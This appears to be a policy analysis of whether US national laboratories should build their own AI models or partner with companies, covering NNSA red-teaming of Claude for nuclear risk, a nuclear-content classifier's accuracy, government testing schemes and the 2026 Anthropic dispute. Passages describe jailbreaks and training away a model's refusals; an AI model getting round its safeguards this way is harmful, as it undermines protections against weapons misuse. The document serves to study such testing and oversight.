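| All work by people who had used generative AI in the past week | Their usual hours | 3.8% less on average | Survey of workers in general |

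The reactor draft was incomplete, and the software, made by Everstar and run on Microsoft's cloud, also listed the information that was still missing (Smith, 2026, *DOE Demonstrates AI Tool to Accelerate Nuclear Reactor Licensing*). Engineers have to fill the gaps and check every page. DOE compared the single day with the usual time for the task, not with a second team preparing the same document by hand, and the published accounts do not give the number of errors or the hours of checking. The draft is still promising because the software converted a real safety document and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took part in the test.

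The image figure excludes the work of fine-tuning the models, which the team can spread over many experiments. Meta's account also does not include an error rate for the labels. But the saving is large enough that it would remain even after a good deal of checking by hand.

The survey results are less encouraging. About half of the users saved almost no time, some saved more than 20%, and a few took longer. If Livermore's 10,000 staff saved the average amount, the total would equal the working time of 380 full-time employees. That would be well worth paying for, but each person would be only about 4% faster on average, and Genesis is meant to double productivity. Scientists may gain more than other workers, and the agents of late 2026 can do much more than the tools respondents had when surveyed. The laboratories could measure the gains by giving randomly chosen teams access first and comparing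 their progress with that of teams still waiting.

These results would hold whoever owned the model. They support using AI at the laboratories and show that companies' models can already deliver some of its benefits. An in-house model would have to do clearly better on some task to justify its cost.

### Secret data that a company cannot have

The need to use classified data is the best argument for training models inside the laboratories. In Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025), Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia says companies' language models often answer questions about NNSA's work poorly because they lack access to the laboratories' specialised data. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in an NNSA programme office, wants a lasting ability to train and retrain models on classified datasets. The need is substantial, since seven of the 26 Genesis challenges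 concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American.

Rajamanickam's team has built a prototype, called Chandler, that learns from data at Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore without moving the data between them. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own computer. Software then collects the three sets of weights and averages them. In the simplest version, where every laboratory counts equally, each new weight is

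*w* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃) / 3

where *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are the values from the three laboratories. The software sends the averaged weights back, and the next round begins. This is called federated learning.

A model may memorise parts of its training data, so its weights can still contain secrets. The team is still working to prevent this. Sandia Lab News does not give Chandler's size or any test scores. The prototype shows that the three laboratories can train a model together under strict security, but it does not yet show that the model is better than o3 at weapons questions.

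Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026) proposes to use the laboratory's experimental data, including results from weapons tests, to build "frontier-class AI models". The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before 1992, and nobody can now collect more data of this kind. But a model would have to learn to write code and reason in English from the same public text that companies use, not from test records, and pretraining on that text is the expensive part of building a model.

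Supporters of partnership can therefore reply that laboratories should bring the model to the data. Staff can prompt an existing model with secret documents on an isolated machine or fine-tune it there, and federated learning also works for fine-tuning. In December 2025, NNSA (2025) asked AI developers and cloud companies for ideas on classified development, training data and forms of partnership, so the agency evidently does not think it has to do everything alone.

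This reply is convincing if a supplier lets the laboratories change its model's weights. OpenAI may not want them to do that with a closed model, and it is unclear from the Venado announcements whether they can. The laboratories could change the weights of a good open-weight model without further permission. The laboratories would have a stronger case for pretraining if they fine-tuned the best available model on classified data and it still failed at important tasks. They do not appear to have published such a test, though they could have done one in secret.

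### Questions that a commercial model refuses

Companies train their models to refuse requests for help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A weapons designer or a scientist studying defences against a pathogen may ask much the same questions for legitimate reasons. A laboratory that built its own model could set the model's rules and allow it to answer them.

There seem to be no public figures on how often commercial models refuse laboratory tasks. Occasional refusals are a nuisance, but a model that avoids plutonium chemistry altogether would be useless to much of Los Alamos. The laboratories could easily count refusals on a set of real tasks, and DOE could publish the totals without the questions.

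A company can also relax its rules for customers it trusts. OpenAI's plan to have cleared staff review uses at Los Alamos suggests it was willing to consider sensitive work case by case. The laboratory would still need the company's consent each time, and the company might refuse a use that the government considers lawful and necessary. With an open-weight model, laboratory staff can train away most refusals themselves. This takes far less computing than pretraining, but it makes the security of the altered copy more important.

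### Repeating a result years later

Cappello and colleagues advise researchers to keep track of model versions and use them consistently. This is hard with a hosted model because the supplier may change or retire it. The problem is especially serious for nuclear weapons work, because an engineer in 2040 may need to know why a colleague in 2026 judged an ageing part safe.

Partners can solve most of this problem by fixing the model version in a contract or by storing a copy of the weights. The copy of o3 on Venado does not change unless someone replaces it, which is its main defect but an advantage here.

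Whoever trained the model, staff have to save its weights, the prompts, the settings, the software around it and the original answers. Even then, small differences in how two chips round numbers can change a word in an answer, and everything after that word may change too. A laboratory should therefore base safety judgments on calculations and measurements that people can check without the model, rather than on its answer alone.

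The laboratory will also need the records for longer than the hardware lasts. Grider told Vox that a supercomputer at Los Alamos now lasts about three to five years, so someone will probably have to move o3 to another machine before 2030 if the laboratory wants to keep using it. Los Alamos should make sure that its licence allows the move, and that it can keep the old weights when OpenAI delivers new ones.

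## Testing AI models for nuclear risk

NNSA began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risk in 2024 without a frontier model of its own. This testing requires knowledge of nuclear weapons and access to the model, and neither the government nor the company has both. But if DOE started training rival models, companies could reasonably ask whether it would judge theirs fairly.

### What each side knows

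An AI company can question its model to find out whether it could help someone make a nuclear weapon, but few of the company's staff have the clearance or expertise to tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one. NNSA's experts can tell the difference, but the law limits what they may explain to people without clearances. Even confirming that an answer is correct could reveal a secret. NNSA also does not have the model and cannot see what users ask it.

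OpenAI had only unclassified information when it assessed o1's nuclear risk in 2024. Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote the questions for two of its tests, one of which had 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering. OpenAI concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon, but it acknowledged that a full evaluation would require DOE's help.

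*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) made this division of labour official in October 2024. The Commerce Department would lead voluntary testing for most dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and DOE would lead on nuclear risk. NNSA was to finish its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. DOE also had to report to the president every year on its findings and on whether corrective action was needed.

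The memorandum called for testing each model as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning that might improve its performance. Without the fine-tuning, testers may conclude that a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question when it is only refusing to answer.

### Claude in a top-secret environment

In April 2024, before the memorandum, NNSA's experts began "red-teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet (trying to make it misbehave to find its weaknesses), according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. They worked in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. By November they were testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025.

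Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, a summary of a WIRED article, quotes Anthropic's Marina Favaro as saying that NNSA tested successive Claude models in its own secure cloud after the pilot. The government's dispute with Anthropic interrupted the collaboration in 2026.

Anthropic withheld the pilot's findings because the subject is sensitive. That is a good reason to keep the questions and answers secret, but without any results, outsiders cannot tell whether Claude gave dangerous help. NNSA could publish an overall rating for each model without revealing anything technical.

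The WIRED article also casts doubt on how much danger there is to find. The basic science is 80 years old, and North Korea showed that a determined country can get the bomb without a chatbot. That is reassuring about states, which can train their own experts, but less so about small groups that have no experts to ask. Testing also costs little compared with the harm it might prevent.

### How the classifier works

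On 21 August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that it had developed with NNSA and DOE's laboratories to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. A classifier is software that sorts things into categories, as a spam filter sorts email. Developers typically build one from examples already labeled with the correct category. The classifier gives each new conversation a score and flags those above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful conversations but also flags more harmless ones.

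Judging a classifier therefore requires two figures. The detection rate is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones it flags.

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish possible weapons work from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it, and they turned it into a classifier. Real conversations would have been the best test, but Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so it used examples from NNSA to generate synthetic prompts. There were more than 300 of these, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the process.

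Anthropic reports that the classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures reveal the make-up of the test. If a share *h* of the prompts was harmful, then

0.948*h* + (1 − *h*) = 0.962

which gives *h* ≈ 0.73. Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas almost all real questions about nuclear subjects are innocent.

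If the total was close to 300, the test therefore included only about 80 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless prompts would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about one time in 20. Zero false alarms is a good result, but a test this small cannot show that the rate is low enough for millions of conversations. Anthropic also did not report whether the final figures came from new prompts. If it reused prompts from earlier rounds, the score would overstate the classifier's accuracy.

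### Why most alarms can be false

Imagine a million conversations about nuclear subjects, 100 of which are harmful. At the reported detection rate, the classifier would catch about 95 of them. The number of innocent people it flags depends on the false-alarm rate. If *p* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, then

share of flagged conversations that are harmful = *dp* / (*dp* + *a*(1 − *p*))

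| False-alarm rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 3.7% | 95 | 37,000 | 0.3% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, more than 99 of every 100 flags would be mistakes. If Anthropic blocked every flagged conversation, it would mostly obstruct students, engineers and people reading the news.

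A second check can clear false alarms. Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. A further step called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. In the example with a 1% false-alarm rate, a second step that cleared 99% of the false alarms would leave about 100, which staff could easily read along with the 95 harmful conversations.

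When Anthropic announced the classifier, it was running on a portion of Claude's traffic. The best evidence from real use is that it caught prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know about the classifier and so could not have adapted to it. But their prompts were deliberately alarming and may be easier to spot than a careful user's questions. Anthropic did not report a false-alarm rate for real traffic or the number of genuine attempts at misuse. The share of harmful conversations that the classifier misses is even harder to measure, because someone would have to search a huge number of unflagged conversations to find a few harmful ones.

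Even so, the collaboration produced a working safeguard without requiring NNSA to read users' conversations, Anthropic to learn the secrets behind the list, or the laboratories to train a frontier model.

### Other developers

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build similar classifiers with NNSA. It is unclear whether any have done so. NNSA does not appear to have published nuclear test results for any company's models.

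The laboratories' early safety work with OpenAI concerned biology. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI announces US National Laboratories partnership*, OpenAI described working with Los Alamos to assess whether advanced models could help create biological weapons, and expected the cooperation to extend to nuclear and other risks. Los Alamos National Laboratory says it also helped assess o1's reasoning. Having OpenAI's model weights on Venado may make it easier to test the models for nuclear risk, though neither side has described such tests.

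Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made their agreements with the Commerce Department. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) may test their models before release, including in classified settings, and that experts from other agencies can take part. NNSA could test these companies' models for nuclear risk through CAISI. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers often gave it versions with safeguards weakened or removed.

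### The voluntary scheme of 2026

NNSA's formal mandate to test AI models for nuclear risk is now uncertain. On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), whose public text does not assign this testing to anyone. It directs DOE to apply AI to national security through Genesis, help plan secure computing facilities and a test range, and form security partnerships with companies, which may include joint red-teaming. The memorandum also promised a classified annex within 90 days, and NNSA's old task may have moved there. An undated web page, the Department of Energy's *AI*, still describes NNSA as the government's lead for this testing.

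Three days earlier, the president had set up a separate scheme for testing models before release. The White House order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The testing covers only cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models qualify. The order does not mention DOE or NNSA and rules out compulsory licences for new models.

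The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its framework for voluntary AI testing, but it did not disclose the document, the tests or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". But neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or disclose who took part.

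Some secrecy is necessary, since a published list of what a model can attack would help attackers. Hiding the rules is harder to justify. Breaking Defense quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objecting that a company can decline to take part but cannot see or contest the classified test behind the label "covered frontier model". The public may also be getting less information than before. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

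The scheme leaves out open-weight models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. These models need testing for nuclear risk before release more than others do, because their developers cannot later add a safeguard like Anthropic's classifier to copies that other people run.

Under the timetable in Biden's memorandum, thirty days would be enough for NNSA to test a model for nuclear risk if it received the model on the first day. The White House could add NNSA to the scheme without creating a new agency or asking companies for more time.

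### A bill to put testing in DOE

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want compulsory DOE testing of AI models for much more than nuclear risk. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would give DOE 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who released such a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would test for risks such as loss of human control, deception by the model and use by foreign adversaries, and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

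The bill would also affect the choice between building and partnering, because DOE could obtain the weights of every leading American model without training one. However, it could demand them only for the programme, so scientists could not automatically use them for research. DOE would also have to protect the collected weights from foreign spies, who would have a strong motive to steal them.

The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold would miss some models that matter, because a scientific model could be far below it and still contain a lot of information about nuclear physics. Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is well above the threshold. But if Genesis-Science-1 uses 33 billion weights per token, it would have to train on about 500 trillion tokens to reach it.

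The bill has made little progress. Its last recorded action was referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that a year later the sponsors were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson and President Trump opposed new AI rules. There is no sign of a vote since, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

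Democrats will then control both chambers, so a new version may have a better chance, but it faces competing proposals that do not rely on DOE. A draft bill would require outside audits of the largest developers twice a year (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, for the new Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The administration has considered an independent regulator modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

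### Building models and judging them

The Department of Energy (DOE) has already planned both to test companies' AI models and to build models itself. Its *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) welcomed NNSA's role in the testing and promoted the department's plans to build models under FASST.

Sitaraman and Pascal argue for public AI in general on the grounds that people who build models are better at judging them. The same argument supports having one institution both build and test models. But testers can gain much of that skill without building a frontier model, and CAISI carried out its evaluations without having one.

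Testers seem to be short of staff and computing power. In *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says that CAISI has fewer technical staff and less computing power than the big technology companies. DOE could help with both. Lending a testing team part of an existing supercomputer would cost far less than a frontier training run and would improve the tests more.

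The objection to having DOE both build and test models is that it would have a stake in the results. If it had spent billions on its own model, its officials would look better when a company's model failed a safety test and worse when theirs did. Even honest testers might examine a rival's model more severely. Companies would also have good reason to withhold unreleased weights from a department that could learn from them.

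DOE's history is a warning against having one agency both promote a technology and regulate its safety. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, did both for nuclear power. Critics complained that promoting the industry weakened its safety regulation, and in 1974 Congress split the commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety regulation, and the laboratories went to an agency that later became part of DOE.

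A tester that buys models instead of building them can still have a conflict of interest. DOE's laboratories receive free computing and model access from companies through Genesis, so a harsh evaluation could upset a donor. Anthropic cited the nuclear classifier as past work when it proposed to expand its arrangements with DOE. NSA has a similar conflict. Defense One cites a report that the agency uses Anthropic's Mythos to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in foreign ones. NSA therefore wants early access to the most capable models, while also deciding which models the government should examine before release.

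The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises NSA for both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments, because these centres do not depend on developers' money. Most DOE laboratories are also federally funded research centres, but their Genesis partnerships make them a poor fit for this job.

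Nuclear risk is a special case because hardly anyone outside DOE knows enough to replace NNSA as the tester. The practical answer is to give the testers a separate budget and managers from the people who build or buy models. The testers should write down what counts as a failure before they see a model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also calls for blind evaluations where feasible, in which the testers do not know whose model they are testing. This would help, although an experienced tester may recognise a model from its style.

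The laboratories could still train a model on classified data for their own use, since it would not compete with companies' products. A general model that DOE promoted to the public would create a much greater conflict of interest. Genesis-Science-1 might too, because DOE is helping to make it and wants the release to succeed. NNSA is the obvious body to test that model for nuclear risk, but DOE should ask cleared experts from another agency to review NNSA's results before Arcee AI publishes the weights.

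## What happens when a supplier is cut off

In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the products of Anthropic, whose Claude models several national laboratories had adopted or were trying out. The order came after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. The company had not withdrawn its service or run out of money. A laboratory's cheapest protection against such an order is a second company's model that its staff have already tested. A frontier model of its own would also have kept running, but it would have cost far more, and a president could order the laboratory to stop using it too.

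### The quarrel over two uses of Claude

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026). The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for every lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision.

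Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued that existing law already restricts both uses and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing" (R&D World, *Can your lab still use Claude?*). The Pentagon was also concerned that officers would have no time to consult a supplier during a nuclear missile attack. Salem cites a report that the two sides argued over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down such a missile.

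Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that AI is too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that it could enable surveillance on a new scale, including through private data that the government buys. This is a fair answer to Michael, since a use may be lawful only because lawmakers never foresaw it. The Pentagon offered to acknowledge the legal restrictions in writing, but Anthropic said the proposed wording would let the military disregard the safeguards at will.

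On 27 February, about an hour before the Pentagon's deadline, Trump wrote on social media that every federal agency must "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, but he allowed six months to phase it out. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) describes the six months as applying only to the Pentagon, while FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* describes them as applying to any agency already using the technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it.

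OpenAI announced its own agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks shortly afterwards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If so, the Pentagon may have objected less to Anthropic's principles than to how Anthropic worded them, or to a company having final authority over what they meant.

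### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, which challenged him in two courts. On 3 March he made a formal finding under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He also used section 3252, an older provision that covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary".

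Anthropic brought its challenge to section 3252 in California. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) also named civilian departments such as Treasury and State, because the president's order applied well beyond the Pentagon. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin paused the government-wide ban but gave the government seven days to appeal before her order took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). The Justice Department filed a notice of appeal on 2 April. By 6 April, 38 days after the president's order, agencies were telling workers that they could log in to Claude again, as Swift (2026) reports in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*.

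Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and made the injunction permanent. She found that a company openly enforcing the terms of its contract is not an adversary engaged in sabotage.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under FASCSA in a 2–1 ruling on 25 September. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but considered its motives legally irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

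The reasoning could apply to other companies, because all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the government could use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants to do.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced the decision four days before completing the formal finding and supplied the reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs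 Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

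The Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products for now, according to a spokesperson cited in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Civilian agencies, including DOE, are allowed to use them, so a laboratory can use Claude for DOE's research. But it would probably have to keep Claude out of any project the Pentagon pays for.

### What the laboratories lost

At least three laboratories had access to Claude by February: Livermore, Berkeley Lab and Idaho National Laboratory. FedScoop reports that Idaho was testing it for coding. Brookhaven's computing division had approved a government version of Claude and hoped to offer it from March, free until August, according to a message to staff from Nilsson (2026), *BNL supported LLM plans*.

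DOE reacted more slowly than some departments. In early March it told Salem that it was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". It gave the same answer on 17 March, according to The Hill's *'Nobody really knows'* (2026). The review therefore covered the laboratories' everyday use of Claude and NNSA's work with Anthropic on nuclear risk. DOE does not appear to have published the outcome.

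It is also unclear whether Livermore switched Claude off, and if so for how long. If the lab stopped using Claude on the day of the order and resumed when the first agencies did, its staff went without it for about five and a half weeks. They may never have lost access if Livermore was still waiting for instructions when Judge Lin paused the ban.

The order was harder to interpret for the laboratories because contractors run nearly all of them. Officials told The Hill they did not know whether the order applied to contractors who used Claude in their own work. Hegseth's first announcement was broader and, read literally, would have stopped Honeywell, a military contractor whose subsidiary runs Sandia, from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal finding of 3 March covered only work for the Pentagon.

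On 3 March, Berkeley Lab directed staff to internal guidance on Claude "in light of recent federal direction" (Van Every, *Anthropic/Claude Usage Update*, 2026). The laboratory's undated *Cloud Provider Terms of Service* gives terms for using Claude through CBorg, the laboratory's AI service. The terms mention Fable, a Claude model that Anthropic released in June, so Berkeley was probably offering Claude in the summer or later.

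The Department of Health and Human Services switched Claude off within hours, so its experience better shows what users can lose in a sudden stop. The department promised in an internal email to preserve users' history, but an official there told The Hill that people lost their chats and the code they were writing. A laboratory would risk the same loss if its scientists kept prompts, code and half-finished analyses only in a supplier's system. They can save copies elsewhere at little expense, whichever model they use.

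Public sources do not make clear whether NNSA's nuclear-risk work with Anthropic stopped during the review. A halt would have left the company without NNSA's help in updating the nuclear classifier and judging new models, though the classifier would have kept working because it runs on Anthropic's systems. The dispute was not about this work, and losing it would have made the public slightly less safe.

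### The June withdrawal

In June the government restricted two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for a different reason. On 11 June Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic, told the treasury secretary that users could jailbreak the models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), cybersecurity experts later disputed the warning.

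Officials called Anthropic at 1 pm the next day and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models (Demir, 2026, *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*). By 5.30 pm the Commerce Department had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic took both offline worldwide, perhaps because it could not quickly check every user's nationality.

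The administration and Anthropic disagree about who was to blame. *They screwed us*, an Axios article, quotes an administration official's claim that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the models anyway. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. The White House was already worried that Anthropic had given access to Mythos to a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic later revoked that access. A White House official called the Pentagon dispute "completely unrelated".

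In late June, the government allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Newsday reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public around the end of the month but limited Mythos 5 to US organisations the government had approved. The whole episode lasted 20 days, according to Axios.

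Any laboratory that had started using either model would have lost it along with everyone else. Berkeley's terms show that it planned for the use of Fable at some point, but not that its scientists had the model on 12 June. The controls covered only these two models, so laboratory staff could have gone back to an older Claude model or to another company's. A ban on use by foreign nationals would also be particularly awkward for the laboratories, which employ many scientists from abroad. Even if Anthropic had kept the models running for Americans, the foreign members of a research team could not have used them.

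The Pentagon dispute continued that month. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that the National Security Agency, a Pentagon agency eager to use Mythos, lost some of its access. Evidently, an agency's need for a model is not enough to protect it from a decision made higher up.

### Why both sides claim the episode

Supporters of building in-house can point out that the president told the laboratories to stop using a tool because of a dispute over surveillance and weapons that had nothing to do with their research. If DOE had owned an equally good model, its scientists could have ignored the dispute. Sitaraman and Pascal warned in 2024 that a supplier might disagree with the government's policies, as one did two years later.

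Supporters of partnership can reply that Anthropic never stopped serving the laboratories. Amodei said the company still wanted to work with the military within its two limits. Lockwood's prediction, also from 2024, that no major technology company would withhold a critical service over politics has therefore held up, but only narrowly. The government caused the laboratories to lose Claude, and it also controls their budgets. An administration willing to drop Claude over its safeguards could cancel a laboratory's own model if the scientists who built it insisted on similar safeguards.

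The second account of the cause is more accurate, but it does little to help a scientist who has lost access to a model. Laboratories have to plan for losing a supplier, whoever is at fault.

If the government builds its own model, it also loses the check of a supplier that can refuse. Anthropic's limits concerned two uses of AI that could give a president great power over citizens and soldiers. If the government had owned a model as capable as Claude, it could have gone ahead with both without persuading anyone outside the executive branch. People who trust Congress and the courts to prevent abuse will see that as proper democratic control, but Congress has written few rules for such uses, and the Pentagon considered the existing ones enough. A government that wants a frontier model free of any company's terms ought to write stricter limits into law first.

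### Four remedies

A laboratory can lose a model in at least four ways. The developer may refuse a particular use, retire the version that the laboratory relies on, or fail or leave the business. The government may also order staff to stop using the developer's products. The usual remedies protect against different losses.

| Remedy | The company refuses a use | The government bans the company's products | The company fails | The company retires the version |
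|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Protects if another supplier allows the use | Protects | Protects | Work continues, but on a different model |
| A company's weights held on site | Partial: the company cannot switch the copy off, but its licence terms and trained-in refusals remain | Does not protect | Protects if the licence survives | Protects |
| An open-weight model | Mostly protects, since staff can train away most refusals | Does not protect if the ban covers that developer | Protects, but without new versions | Protects |
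| An in-house model | Protects | Protects, unless the government bans the model itself | Protects, as long as Congress pays | Protects, since DOE decides |

Having several suppliers worked fairly well in 2026, though the quality of the fallback also matters. About 100 engineers at the Treasury had been writing code with Claude. In FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, a spokesman said they had moved easily to OpenAI's and Google's tools and were testing xAI's. The State Department had designed its chatbot to run on several companies' models, and a person familiar with the system thought the ban had proved this design right. But the department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, whose information stopped at May 2024, according to TechRadar.

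Berkeley's CBorg is set up much the same way, with models from Anthropic, Google and xAI. But it reaches both Claude and xAI's Grok through Google's or Amazon's cloud, so a dispute with one cloud company could affect several models at once. Switching models is also harder for scientific agents than for a chatbot, because staff may have spent months adjusting the agents' instructions and checks to one model. They would need to run the same tests on the fallback before trusting its results.

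The benefit of a second supplier depends on how likely the two are to disappear together. If *q* is the yearly chance of losing each supplier for reasons of its own, and *c* the chance of an event that removes both, then

chance of losing both = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*²

Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance per year of being cut off independently (*q*), and a shared event has a 2% chance per year of cutting off all of them (*c*). Adding a second supplier then reduces the yearly chance of having no model from nearly 12% to about 3%, and two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from the shared event. A third supplier would help only a little.

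The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, has proposed a contract term that would let agencies use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all refused to sign, agencies could lose all three at once. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon suggests that companies will usually find wording they can accept, but a laboratory should not count on it.

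Keeping the weights on site would have offered little protection from the February order. The Pentagon told its staff to remove all Anthropic products, which would include a copy on an isolated machine. If the president gave the same order about OpenAI, Los Alamos would have to stop using o3 on Venado even though OpenAI could not switch it off. The lab would still have its copy if a court lifted the ban, unless someone had deleted it.

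Local weights would have been more useful in June, because Anthropic could not have taken back a copy held at a laboratory. American staff could perhaps have kept using it while the company and the Commerce Department negotiated. Local weights also protect a laboratory when a company retires a version or goes out of business, both of which are probably more common than a presidential order.

An open-weight model combines this protection with a permanent right to use and change the model, so it is best treated as a second supplier that cannot go bankrupt or change its terms. If Genesis-Science-1 is released as planned, DOE will be able to keep it even if Arcee AI closes. A president could still forbid laboratories to run it, perhaps because the administration disliked the developer or the model's safeguards. The Washington court's reasoning would apply even to refusals trained into a free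 model. Laboratory staff could retrain the model to remove those refusals, but an agency that wanted to exclude the developer might not accept that as a solution.

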